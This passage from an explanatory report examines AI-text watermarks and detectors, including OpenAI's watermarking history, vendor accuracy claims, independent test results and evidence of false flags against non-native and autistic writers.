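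OpenAI was already working on another way to identify ChatGPT's text before it released the classifier. In a November 2022 lecture, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at the company, described a prototype watermark that the engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner had built. Aaronson and Kirchner co-wrote the classifier's announcement with two others.

In Aaronson's scheme, as in Meta's watermark, a secret key gives each candidate token a number r between 0 and 1. The software then picks the candidate with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model assigned to it. Suppose the model gives "cold" a probability of 90% and "bitter" 10%. If r is 0.5 for "cold", its score is 0.46, and "bitter" wins only if its own r is above 0.93. Over all possible values of r, "cold" wins 90% of the time, as it would without the watermark. But the winning tokens tend to have high values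 of r, and anyone with the key can check whether a text's tokens do.

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, from internal documents, that OpenAI had a watermark that was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough text. That figure is hard to compare with others because "effective" might mean the true positive rate or overall accuracy, and the condition about length excludes the short texts on which watermarks do worst. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reports, citing the Journal, that the system had been ready for about a year and that the company was divided over releasing it, which seemed responsible but could hurt its business.

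Two surveys from April 2023 found both support for AI detection and concern about it, according to a Journal passage quoted in Willison (2024), a software developer's blog. In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned, people favored an AI detection tool by four to one. In a survey of ChatGPT users, 69% believed that cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations. Nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

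People often repeat the last figure without the condition about a rival. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*, for example, gives it as the share who would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI introduced watermarking. The users answered a question about one company acting alone, so the survey doesn't measure how many would leave if every major chatbot had a watermark. It also measured what people said they would do, which may overstate how many would switch.

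OpenAI responded to the report by updating a blog post with two reasons for caution. Its watermark detected some AI text well, but people acting in bad faith could easily get around it, btw.media reports. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could discourage non-native English speakers from using AI as a writing aid.

Unlike the concern about the classifier, this concern about non-native speakers involves harm from correct results. Teachers or employers might treat any help with English as cheating, and a lower false positive rate would not prevent that.

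OpenAI said in an update that it was still considering the watermark while it researched alternatives, though Search Engine Journal described the watermark as abandoned. One alternative was metadata for text, a signed record that software could check. This would avoid ordinary false positives because a valid signature can't arise by chance, but the metadata is lost when someone copies plain text into another document.

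### Images: from selected testers to everyone

OpenAI was more open with its image tools, though it began cautiously. In May 2024 it offered an image classifier to a first group of testers, including research laboratories and nonprofit news organizations. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier recognized about 98% of images from DALL·E 3, the company's image generator, and wrongly attributed fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI to DALL·E 3. The error rate was higher for images from other AI generators, between 5% and 10% of which the classifier attributed to DALL·E 3.

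Two years later OpenAI opened a verification tool to the public. It is a different kind of detector, because it looks for marks that OpenAI has put into a file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes two of these marks, provenance metadata in the C2PA format (an industry standard for signed records of how a file was made) and an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind's SynthID family. The metadata holds more information, but a screenshot or a change of file format can destroy it. The watermark is more likely to survive.

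If the tool finds neither mark, its result is inconclusive, because someone may have removed them. This result is harder to misread than a percentage score. A person who uploads their own photograph should see that the tool found no signal, rather than an estimate of how artificial the picture looks. This expectation is based on the tool's design, because OpenAI gave no error rates in the announcement.

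The tool covered only images when it opened in May 2026. OpenAI added audio in July, along with a way for other companies to build the check into their own software. By early December the OpenAI verification page accepted PDFs too, but users could not paste in plain text.

### A text watermark for Europe

In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would watermark Claude's text, OpenAI's marks were mainly for images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). On 5 October, OpenAI announced a text watermark too. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents the watermark as a response to the EU's AI Act and describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations".

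OpenAI's new watermark is called textGrain. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI would add it to eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding assistant, for EU users over the following weeks. Business customers who build on OpenAI's models could switch it on anywhere, for selected models. OpenAI didn't make it a global default. It also plans to release the technology as open source.

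OpenAI reported detection rates at a target false positive rate of 1%. For writing about psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. Rijo reports that detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed. OpenAI also said that textGrain did at least as well as the other methods it tested, including SynthID for text, but Rijo found no figures for that comparison.

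The technology hasn't necessarily declined, even though these numbers look much worse than the 99.9% of 2024. The older figure assumed there was enough text, and OpenAI hasn't said how closely textGrain resembles the earlier watermark. The new figures are more useful because they come with a passage length and a false positive rate.

They also make it possible to compare OpenAI's detectors by likelihood ratio, the measure of how strong a flag is as evidence.

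| OpenAI detector | AI work detected | Other work wrongly flagged | Likelihood ratio | Who could use it at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, 2023 | 26% | 9% | 2.9 | Anyone |
| Image classifier, 2024 | about 98% | under 0.5% | about 200 or more | Selected testers |
| textGrain, 2026 (200 tokens, psychology) | about 80% | 1% (target) | about 80 | Approved researchers and expert organizations |
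| textGrain, 2026 (a quarter of words changed) | 17% | 1% (target) | about 17 | Approved researchers and expert organizations |

OpenAI opened only the weakest of these detectors, the 2023 classifier, to everyone. The comparison is rough because the company tested the classifier on a challenge set and the others on different material, but the gap in performance is too wide for that to matter much. In 2026 OpenAI cited the risk of missed watermarks and false positives as a reason to keep the textGrain detector off the public web. That reason would have applied even more strongly to the 2023 classifier. The company may have learned from that release, though it may have had other motives.

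Restricting access also prevents people from taking "no watermark found" as proof of honest work, as many would with a public tool. If AI wrote 20% of a set of essays and students then changed a quarter of the words in the AI-written ones, an essay without a flag would still have about a 17% chance of being AI-written. An essay that the 2023 classifier didn't flag would have the same chance.

*OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that newsrooms and research groups can apply for access to the detector, and that OpenAI decides case by case. Those who get access learn only whether the detector found an OpenAI watermark. It doesn't identify the user or reveal any conversation.

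In early December 2026, ChatGPT's text didn't carry a watermark by default outside the EU. Inside the EU it should have, at least for eligible text. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that a grace period ended on 2 December, after which generative AI systems already on the EU market also had to mark their output. The deadline alone doesn't show that OpenAI complied. In a Japanese company's guide to AI watermarks, Timewell (2026) described the rollout as under way on 6 November but couldn't confirm that the mark had reached individual users. Ordinary users in the EU can't check for themselves because the watermark is invisible and they don't have the detector.

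## How accurate are the detectors in use today?

OpenAI stopped offering its style-based detector in 2023, but the best detectors from other vendors have improved a great deal since. In most tests on English prose from before ChatGPT, Pangram and GPTZero now flag under 1% of human-written texts. Both make more mistakes on very short texts, and many more if a teacher treats a "mixed" result as a flag. Turnitin has had much less independent testing than either.

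### What the vendors claim

| Detector | Claimed false positive rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | Under 1% of documents, about 4% of sentences | Document rate covers scores of 20% or more; 300 to 30,000 words |
| GPTZero | 0.08% | Average over four kinds of text in the company's own benchmark |
| Pangram 4 | 0.0041%, or about 1 in 24,000 | Long English texts in complete sentences; at least 50 words |

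Pangram claims the most ambitious figure. Kharisma's *Pangram 4 review* (2026) notes that the figure excludes code, technical manuals and template-based writing, and that no outsider had tested the new version by early August, a week after its release. Pangram (2025) uses the word "delve" to explain the 50-word minimum. The word was nearly 15 times as common in its AI texts as in its human ones, but a single use proves nothing, because anyone might write it. eesel AI's *Pangram 4* reports several accuracy figures from Pangram's website, from "over 99%" to 99.98%, and two false positive rates, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 24,000.

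GPTZero's 0.08% comes from Karr and colleagues' list of vendors' claims. GPTZero is fairly open about its benchmark. In *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, Adam and Cui promise quarterly updates and offer researchers the raw predictions. But the company's figure varies between its tests. In a comparison on 3,000 samples, GPTZero reported a false positive rate of 0.24% for itself and 4.79% for Originality.ai. A competitor's test is a poor basis for judging Originality.ai, but later independent tests also found that it flags more human writing than GPTZero does. The independent comparisons described below don't include Copyleaks, so the best outside figure for it is still the 1 to 2% from Bloomberg's test of 500 essays.

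### How Turnitin's figures changed

When Turnitin launched its detector in April 2023, it said it was 98% confident that the tool could find AI writing, according to K-12 Dive, and claimed a false positive rate under 1%. Soon afterward, its chief product officer, Chechitelli, acknowledged that "real-world use is yielding different results from our lab".

Turnitin then put an asterisk beside scores below 20% to mark them as less reliable, and raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300. It also changed how it combined scores for the first and last few sentences of a document, where it had seen more false positives. In July 2024 it stopped showing scores from 1% to 19%, along with the highlighted passages behind them, as the University of Melbourne's guide to Turnitin explains. The University of Wisconsin–Superior's *Canvas* guide describes the same rule as current.

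The headline figure stayed at "under 1%" throughout, but it came to cover fewer results. A teacher who saw a score of 12% in April 2023 had no reason to doubt that the company's assurance applied to it.

The sentence-level false positive rate of about 4%, which Chechitelli published after the first changes, helps explain why Turnitin hides scores below 20%. If each human-written sentence independently had a 4% chance of being falsely flagged, a 30-sentence essay would have a 71% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.1% chance of the six or more needed to reach 20%. Errors in neighboring sentences probably cluster, so the real chance of reaching 20% is likely higher, but the cutoff still removes most false alarms.

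However, Chechitelli's explanation of the 4% is confusing because it describes the chance that a highlighted sentence was written by a person, which is not a false positive rate.

Outside tests of Turnitin are few and small. In November 2023, GPTZero reported a false positive rate of 2% for both Turnitin and itself. The larger independent studies that follow did not test Turnitin, so their good results for other detectors don't show that Turnitin is accurate.

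### The University of Chicago comparison

The most detailed independent test is by Jabarian and Imas. They collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each passage, four AI models wrote a counterpart on the same topic and of similar length. The researchers ran all the human and AI passages through three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, the free detector that OpenAI released for GPT-2.

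With a threshold of 0.5, the results were:

| Detector | Human text flagged | GPT-4.1 text missed | Claude Sonnet 4 text missed | Claude Opus 4 text missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16.1% | 18.8% | 37.3% | 2.7% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.7% |

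Pangram flagged no human text as AI-generated, but GPTZero missed less text than Pangram did from three of the four AI models. Originality.ai flagged too little of the text written by Claude Opus 4. RoBERTa flagged nearly all text, both human and AI.

Changing the threshold made little difference for the two leading detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, Pangram's false positive rate fell from 0.1% to zero, while the share of AI text it missed rose from at most 1.4% for any model to at most 3.8%. GPTZero's false positive rate stayed at 0.7% across this range, which suggests that nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1.

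Jabarian and Imas also looked for the threshold that gave each detector the largest gap between its true and false positive rates on each kind of text. The effect of text length is visible at these thresholds.

| Human-written text | Average length | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero | Flagged by Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
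| Blog posts | 199 words | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| News articles | 460 words | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Résumés | 790 words | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Novel excerpts | 967 words | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

At these thresholds, Pangram missed at most 2% of any model's text in any category, Originality.ai at most 4.5%, and GPTZero at most 7%. No school could choose thresholds this way, because it would need to know beforehand who wrote each text. Nor could a school guess them, since Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels.

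Passages under 50 words were harder to classify. Pangram flagged 1.9% of the human-written Amazon reviews of that length and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews, and GPTZero flagged 3.0% and 3.3%. GPTZero also missed 44% of very short news passages by Claude Opus 4. That figure probably comes from only nine passages, since all the miss rates for short news are multiples of one ninth.

The detectors differed most clearly when their false positive rates were capped. With a cap of 1%, Pangram missed at most 0.3% of any model's text, GPTZero 2.9% and Originality.ai 13.7%. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram still missed less than 0.4%, but Originality.ai missed up to 23% and GPTZero missed everything. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of human passages and scored them as high as AI passages, so it could meet the 0.5% cap only by flagging nothing.

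Pangram advertises its result under a stricter cap of 0.01% on false flags, at which it missed about 1 to 2% of AI text. The sample of 1,992 passages is too small to support this result, because a single false flag is a rate of 0.05%, five times the cap. Pangram had one false flag in this part of the test.

GPTZero objected that the researchers had used the wrong number from its software, an average of sentence scores instead of the probability for the whole document. It repeated the test with its December 2025 model and reported one false positive each for itself and Pangram. By its count, it missed 52 of the 7,968 AI passages and Pangram missed 85. The objection is serious because an unsuitable score could explain why GPTZero's performance fell so sharply under the 0.5% cap. The new ranking is weaker evidence because GPTZero tested a newer version of its own detector, apparently against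 Pangram's results from the original study.

### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

The application essays that Isley and colleagues studied, which run from 250 to 500 words, are closer to coursework than novels and product reviews are. Applicants wrote the essays from 2020 to 2022 before ChatGPT's release or at most a day after it, so nearly every flag on them must be false. The ranges below cover those three years.

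| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

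GPTZero produces roughly ten times as many false flags if a reader counts every "mixed" or "AI" label, at any confidence level, than if the reader counts only high-confidence "AI" labels. The increase is even larger for Pangram. An admissions office that questioned everyone with a "mixed" or "AI" label from Pangram would have questioned nearly 12% of the 2022 applicants. Some of those applicants may have used older paraphrasing software, but the rate was already above 6% in 2020.

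The study also allows a rough check of Pangram's claims. Counting only "AI" labels, Pangram flagged at least one essay from an average of 0.3% of applicants. Each applicant wrote about five essays, so Pangram flagged at least 0.06% of essays, 15 times the 0.004% false positive rate it reports for academic essays. Admissions essays may differ from the ones Pangram tested, and the study used an earlier version of the detector, 3.1. A rate of 0.06% is still very low, but a university that relied on the advertised figure would expect one false flag in 25,000 essays and could get 15.

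The researchers first removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks from the files. According to the study's appendix, this changed the label of 1,015 essays (2.7% of the total), 865 of them from AI to not AI. Some of those applicants may have used AI, but teachers can't assume that the error rates in the table apply to assignments uploaded with the title page and question still attached.

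### How much better than in 2023?

Jabarian and Imas regard studies of AI detectors from around 2023 as out of date, and they are right about the leading commercial detectors. There was plenty of evidence for scepticism in 2023, when OpenAI withdrew its classifier and Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools and concluded that detectors were neither accurate nor reliable.

Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022, by 99 published authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Each detector missed at most two of 297 passages that three recent AI models wrote from a simple prompt. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID,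 a large benchmark published in 2024. RAID's AI texts come from older models, so the researchers generated new ones with current models, and both detectors flagged all of them.

A detector that flagged none of 495 human-written passages could still have a false positive rate above zero. If the passages were independent, a detector with a true rate of 0.6% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. But the passages came from 99 authors, five from each. If errors depended entirely on the author, the effective sample size would be 99 and the corresponding rate would be about 3%. Confirming a rate of 1 in 24,000 would take about 72,000 human-written texts with none flagged. Independent tests therefore support a rate "well under 1%" for this kind of writing, but they can't confirm the much lower rates that vendors advertise.

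Even on the cautious reading, the best detectors are now much more accurate than OpenAI's classifier was. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 200 of them by AI, only 42% of that classifier's flags were right. A detector that flags 0.6% of human text and 98% of AI text would flag about five human essays and 196 AI ones, so 98% of its flags would be right. Its likelihood ratio would be about 160. OpenAI tested its classifier on difficult texts, which exaggerates the contrast, but not by enough to change the conclusion. In 2023, OpenAI answered the question of whether detectors work with "In short, no". That is no longer true of the best detectors when someone submits a chatbot's essay unchanged.

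### Why test results conflict

News reports still describe detectors as unreliable, often on the strength of real studies. In MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026), the main evidence is a review in the journal *Discover Education* in October 2026. It covered 90 studies from 2020 to 2026 and found false positives and large differences between tools. The article doesn't name the tools, but a review that begins in 2020 reaches back to detectors built for models such as GPT-2. Pooling those with current products says little about either, as the gap between RoBERTa's 95% and Pangram's zero makes plain. (The article also links to ZeroGPT, a detection vendor, which doesn't inspire confidence.)

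A free detector can score as well as some paid ones. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and gave Pangram an overall score of 0.98 and GPTZero 0.91. Originality.ai tied with a free research detector, ImBD, at 0.90.

Many of the worst results come from texts that mix human and AI writing. MercoPress also describes a February 2026 test on 192 texts, published in the *International Journal for Educational Integrity* according to AcademicJobs, in which Originality.ai was 69% accurate and Turnitin 61%. Both detectors struggled with passages that combined human and AI writing. Turnitin's errors could be mostly missed or misjudged AI passages, with few false flags on wholly human work. Times Higher Education reported that Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays with different amounts of AI text through Turnitin and found that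 it may overstate light AI use and understate heavy use. A detector with that fault could still distinguish fully human essays from fully AI-written ones.

Researchers sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Karr and colleagues had an AI model rewrite research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 so that they would "sound better and more human-like". Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%, though neither had flagged any of the originals. If the detectors are meant to identify text that AI worded, those flags are correct and the rewritten abstracts they didn't flag are misses. But the same flags would point to students who did nothing wrong if their university lets them polish their own work with AI, and the detectors can't detect whether the university allows this.

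Results on deliberate evasion conflict even more sharply. Jabarian and Imas put their AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages in any category, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, on abstracts, and both detectors missed at least 96%. Pangram's success against one humanizer in 2025 evidently didn't extend to another in 2026, although the kind of text also differed. Evasion may not require special software. When Epoch AI showed the models five passages by an author and asked them to imitate the author, Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, each missed about a quarter or more.

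Detectors also change without notice. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of human text and missed up to 37% of AI text. In Epoch AI's test, it flagged 4% of human text and missed almost no AI text written from plain prompts. The tests used different passages, but these results are what one would expect if the company had made its detector more likely to flag text. A school that chose Originality.ai in 2025 for its low false positive rate might not have that rate a year later.

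Benchmarks also use unusually clean text. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero returned any "mixed" verdicts on Epoch AI's 495 human passages. We would expect about seven from Pangram at the lowest rate of "mixed" verdicts it had on admissions essays. Epoch AI's passages were professional prose with titles and headings removed, whereas the applicants' essays came from files that software had to convert to text. The two studies used different versions of Pangram, which may also matter. Average rates on polished prose don't show differences between groups of writers.

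Outside the laboratory, even the two best detectors often disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 it had labeled human. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labeled AI and GPTZero labeled human. Nobody knows which articles AI wrote, so the comparison can't show which detector was right. GPTZero probably missed AI text in many of the 108, since both detectors rarely flag older human writing, but articles only partly edited by AI could also explain the split.

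Pangram employees co-wrote the newspaper study. GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access to its detector, and Pangram did the same for Karr and colleagues, whose conclusions were unfavorable to Pangram. Free access is a much weaker tie than employment, and researchers often need it because large tests are expensive. Jabarian and Imas, who acknowledged funding from their university and Google's cloud research program, declared no conflicts of interest and found low false positive rates for all three commercial detectors. Rankings depend more on who ran the test than these low rates do. Pangram came first in the original Chicago results and promotes them, while GPTZero promotes its own rerun, in which it came first.

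## Which writers are wrongly flagged most often?

The evidence of wrongful flagging is strongest for people who write in English as a second language. In early 2023, seven detectors wrongly flagged most essays in a sample by these writers, but very few essays by American schoolchildren. Later tests of Turnitin and GPTZero found no clear difference on longer texts, so which writers are wrongly flagged most often depends heavily on the detector. Researchers have found a much smaller gap for autistic writers, on one old detector. The evidence about Black students concerns accusations, which people can make without using a detector.

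### The TOEFL essays

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors for *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They used two sets of essays written before ChatGPT, so that every flag would be a false positive. One set was 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, from a Chinese educational forum. The other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14, from a public collection for research on automated grading. In March 2023 they ran both sets through Originality.ai, GPTZero, ZeroGPT, Sapling, Crossplag, OpenAI's GPT-2 detector and a tool from Quill.org.

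On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, meaning their wording was more predictable.

To test whether vocabulary was responsible, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. They also asked it to simplify the word choices in the American essays, as if a non-native speaker had written them.

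| Essays | Flagged as written | Flagged after ChatGPT changed the wording |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL, vocabulary enriched | 61% | 12% |
| American, vocabulary simplified | 5% | 57% |

The result for the TOEFL essays is more convincing than the one for the American essays. Once ChatGPT had simplified the American essays, they were partly AI-written, so some of the new flags may have been correct. But the detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often after ChatGPT had reworded them than when the students had written them alone, and correct detection of AI writing can't explain that.

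Liang and colleagues call it a paradox that non-native writers might need to use AI to avoid being falsely accused of using it. Doing so would probably backfire with the best current detectors, since Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero often flagged human-written abstracts that AI had polished. They add that English learners who use AI to translate their own work run a similar risk.

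### How far the result reaches

The study found a gap of 56 percentage points. Even if the seven detectors had all behaved identically, so that the study had only 91 and 88 independent results, the margin of error would be about 11 points. The small sample, which critics often point to, is therefore not the study's main weakness.

A bigger problem is that the two groups differ in more than their first language. The TOEFL writers were practicing for a particular exam and probably learned set phrases and structures, while the Americans were much younger and had different assignments. All the TOEFL essays came from a single forum, so they may represent Chinese test-takers better than non-native speakers in general. The paper also acknowledges that most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2 and newer ones might behave differently.

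*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detectors for Russian text, points out that if detectors give higher scores to writing produced under strict rules, some of the apparent effect of group membership may come from the conditions in which members usually write. A native speaker writing a timed essay to a fixed plan might also be flagged more often.

Liang and colleagues also measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, an AI conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, and the difference remained after the team adjusted for reviewers' ratings. This suggests that the pattern extends to professional researchers. But the difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.035), a country is a rough guide to someone's first language, and the team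 didn't run the abstracts through the detectors.

In The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023), Liang said that "the design of many GPT detectors inherently discriminates against non-native authors". That fairly describes detectors that treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, but the experiment can't show that it applies to detectors built in other ways. People still apply the 2023 result to current tools. In *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (2026), Do calls the UK's international students "the group these tools misread most", but the only figures given for non-native writers come from the TOEFL essays. Do, who runs an education technology company, also mentions a study that found no false positives in 160 real student assignments, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2%.

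### Turnitin's reply

Liang and colleagues didn't test Turnitin's detector. Adamson, a scientist at Turnitin, objected in *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners* that all 91 TOEFL essays in their study were under 150 words, too short for the detector to score.

Adamson then ran Turnitin's detector on essays from three open collections that the company hadn't used for training. He compared native speakers with English learners on short texts (150 to 300 words) and longer ones (at least 300 words), sampling up to 2,000 texts for each of the four groups. On the longer texts, false positive rates for both native speakers and learners were slightly above Turnitin's 1% target, but neither that excess nor the small difference between them was statistically significant. On the short texts, the rates were well above 1% and the gap was larger.

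This is good evidence that Turnitin's gap on longer essays was far smaller than 56 points, but weaker evidence that there was no gap. With 2,000 texts in each group and false positive rates near 1%, chance alone could easily produce a difference of half a percentage point. If the true rates were 1.0% for native speakers and 1.6% for learners, a test of this size would more likely than not miss the difference, even though learners would be falsely flagged 60% more often.

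Most of the learners' texts were short persuasive or informative pieces, similar to secondary-school essays. Adamson says no comparable public collection of full-length university work was available, so the sample leaves out much of what Turnitin's customers submit.

Before Turnitin raised its minimum length from 150 words to 300, it scored essays in the length range where Adamson found the larger gap. The version he tested may have differed from the one at launch, but English learners who submitted short assignments in spring 2023 probably faced a higher risk of being wrongly flagged than their classmates.

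### A detector built for one exam

Hao argues that people overreacted to the TOEFL result, and that "carefully developed detectors do not necessarily bias against non-native English speakers". That claim rests on two 2024 papers by Yang Jiang, Hao and two colleagues. Hao's own experiment didn't compare groups of writers.

Those papers used GRE essays. Jiang, a research scientist at ETS, which runs the exam, says the team built its own detectors for essays written by ChatGPT and compared their results for native and non-native speakers. The detectors identified AI essays with close to 100% accuracy, and Hao reports that they showed no bias against non-native speakers.

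ETS had advantages that a detection vendor lacks. Its questions are fixed, candidates write under supervision, and it has many human essays by both native and non-native speakers. A detector trained on these essays can learn to recognize a non-native speaker's GRE essay as normal human writing. A commercial detector has to classify a history paper or a lab report without any information about the student who submitted it.

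The ETS work and the TOEFL experiment are therefore compatible. Liang and colleagues showed that detectors available to the public in 2023 were biased on one set of essays, and Jiang's team showed that a specialist detector could avoid this bias. The second result doesn't protect a student whose university uses a different detector. Hao partly agrees, warning that detectors may have unequal error rates for second-language writers and people with atypical writing styles.

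### Newer evidence on non-native writers

Isley and colleagues' study of admissions essays is a better test of a current commercial product. They ran GPTZero on real applications, using a much newer version than the one among the seven detectors in the TOEFL experiment. They found no evidence that it had a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for applicants who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores.

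False flags were rare in the years before ChatGPT, probably affecting only a few dozen applicants, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The applicants were also seeking places on a selective master's program and probably had better English than many students who are still learning the language. Even so, a gap anywhere near the 2023 one would have been obvious.

In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The flag rates for both groups were close to zero before ChatGPT, so most of the difference probably comes from greater use of AI by international applicants rather than from detector bias. Counts of accusations also combine the detector's errors with real differences in behavior. An international applicant who wrote without AI may still be harmed by the group's higher flag rate if it makes readers less willing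 to believe a denial.

However, *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems more often labeled essays by English learners as machine-written. The problem evidently persisted after the detectors of 2023, although a result across sixteen systems doesn't show how any particular product performs.

Some studies that compare detector accuracy for native and non-native writers are weak evidence of how often each group is wrongly flagged. *Who Writes What* ran ten free detectors on 5,138 essays, mostly by Asian learners of English, and on AI essays that imitated the same kinds of writers. Its accuracy figures combine both sets, with twelve AI essays for every human one, so a detector that wrongly flagged half of a group's human essays would lose less than four percentage points of accuracy. Binoculars was more accurate for learners of English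 as a foreign language (94.8%) than for native speakers (89.8%), but this mostly shows whose AI imitations were easier to catch, and the study had only 73 native speakers. The result is therefore not good evidence against the TOEFL finding. The study also found no significant effect of the writer's sex for any detector.

### What happens when an editor improves the English

Park and colleagues compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers before and after a native-speaking editor revised them. This avoids a problem with comparing groups of people, which always leaves some doubt about what else differs between them. The manuscripts date from 2018 to 2025, and more than three quarters are from before 2023.

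Editing reduced the number of flags for some detectors and increased it for others. If detectors simply penalized non-native English, editing should have reduced flags for all of them. The table covers the 57,207 most heavily edited documents, where the editor's additions and deletions totaled more than 20% of the original length.

| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
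| MAGE | 25.3% | 9.4% |
| RADAR | 73.1% | 66.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.8% | 29.6% |
| LastDE+ | 20.0% | 26.2% |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |

MAGE is more likely to flag an author who can't afford an editor, while Fast-DetectGPT is more likely to flag one who paid for editing. So "bias against non-native writers" can describe two different problems, and a change that fixes one could make the other worse.

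The comparisons between versions deserve more trust than the 13 detectors' false positive rates, which ranged from 0% to 100% on manuscripts from before ChatGPT. Those rates depend on the single threshold the researchers applied to every detector, and the paper gives two rates for RADAR on originals from the same years, 88.3% in one analysis and 75.8% in another. By the researchers' own standard, editing had effects large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors.

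The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show that non-native speakers are flagged more often. It also didn't test Turnitin, GPTZero, Pangram or any other commercial detector. One of its three authors, Jeong, works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The company has a commercial interest in warning people that detectors misjudge edited prose, though the finding that some detectors flag edited work less often doesn't obviously serve that interest.

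*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that this kind of bias is difficult to remove because detectors largely measure how typical a text is, meaning how closely it matches what a language model would predict. If typical wording is both the evidence of AI authorship and the cause of false positives, a developer can't eliminate the false positives without losing the evidence. The paper presents this as an impossibility result, similar to known theorems about conflicts between different standards of fairness.

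The argument is about typical prose, which isn't the same as non-native prose. A learner may use common words in uncommon ways, and one habit could raise the score while the other lowers it. A high enough threshold can also prevent nearly all false flags, as GPTZero's results on the older admissions essays suggest. But when such a detector does wrongly flag someone, that person is likely to write in a very conventional way, whatever their first language.

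### Autistic writers

Autistic people have reported that readers and detectors mistake their writing for AI. Chambers and Kelley tested this by running 59,947 Reddit posts, each from a different person, through the detector that OpenAI released for GPT-2 in 2019. They labeled posts from 13 forums about autism "likely autistic" and compared them with posts from 12 general forums that also feature long personal stories.

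The detector flagged 1.9% of the likely-autistic posts and 1.5% of the others. After adjusting for features such as post length, sentence length and perplexity, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 1.25. For rare outcomes, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates, so the likely-autistic posts were about 25% more likely to be flagged.

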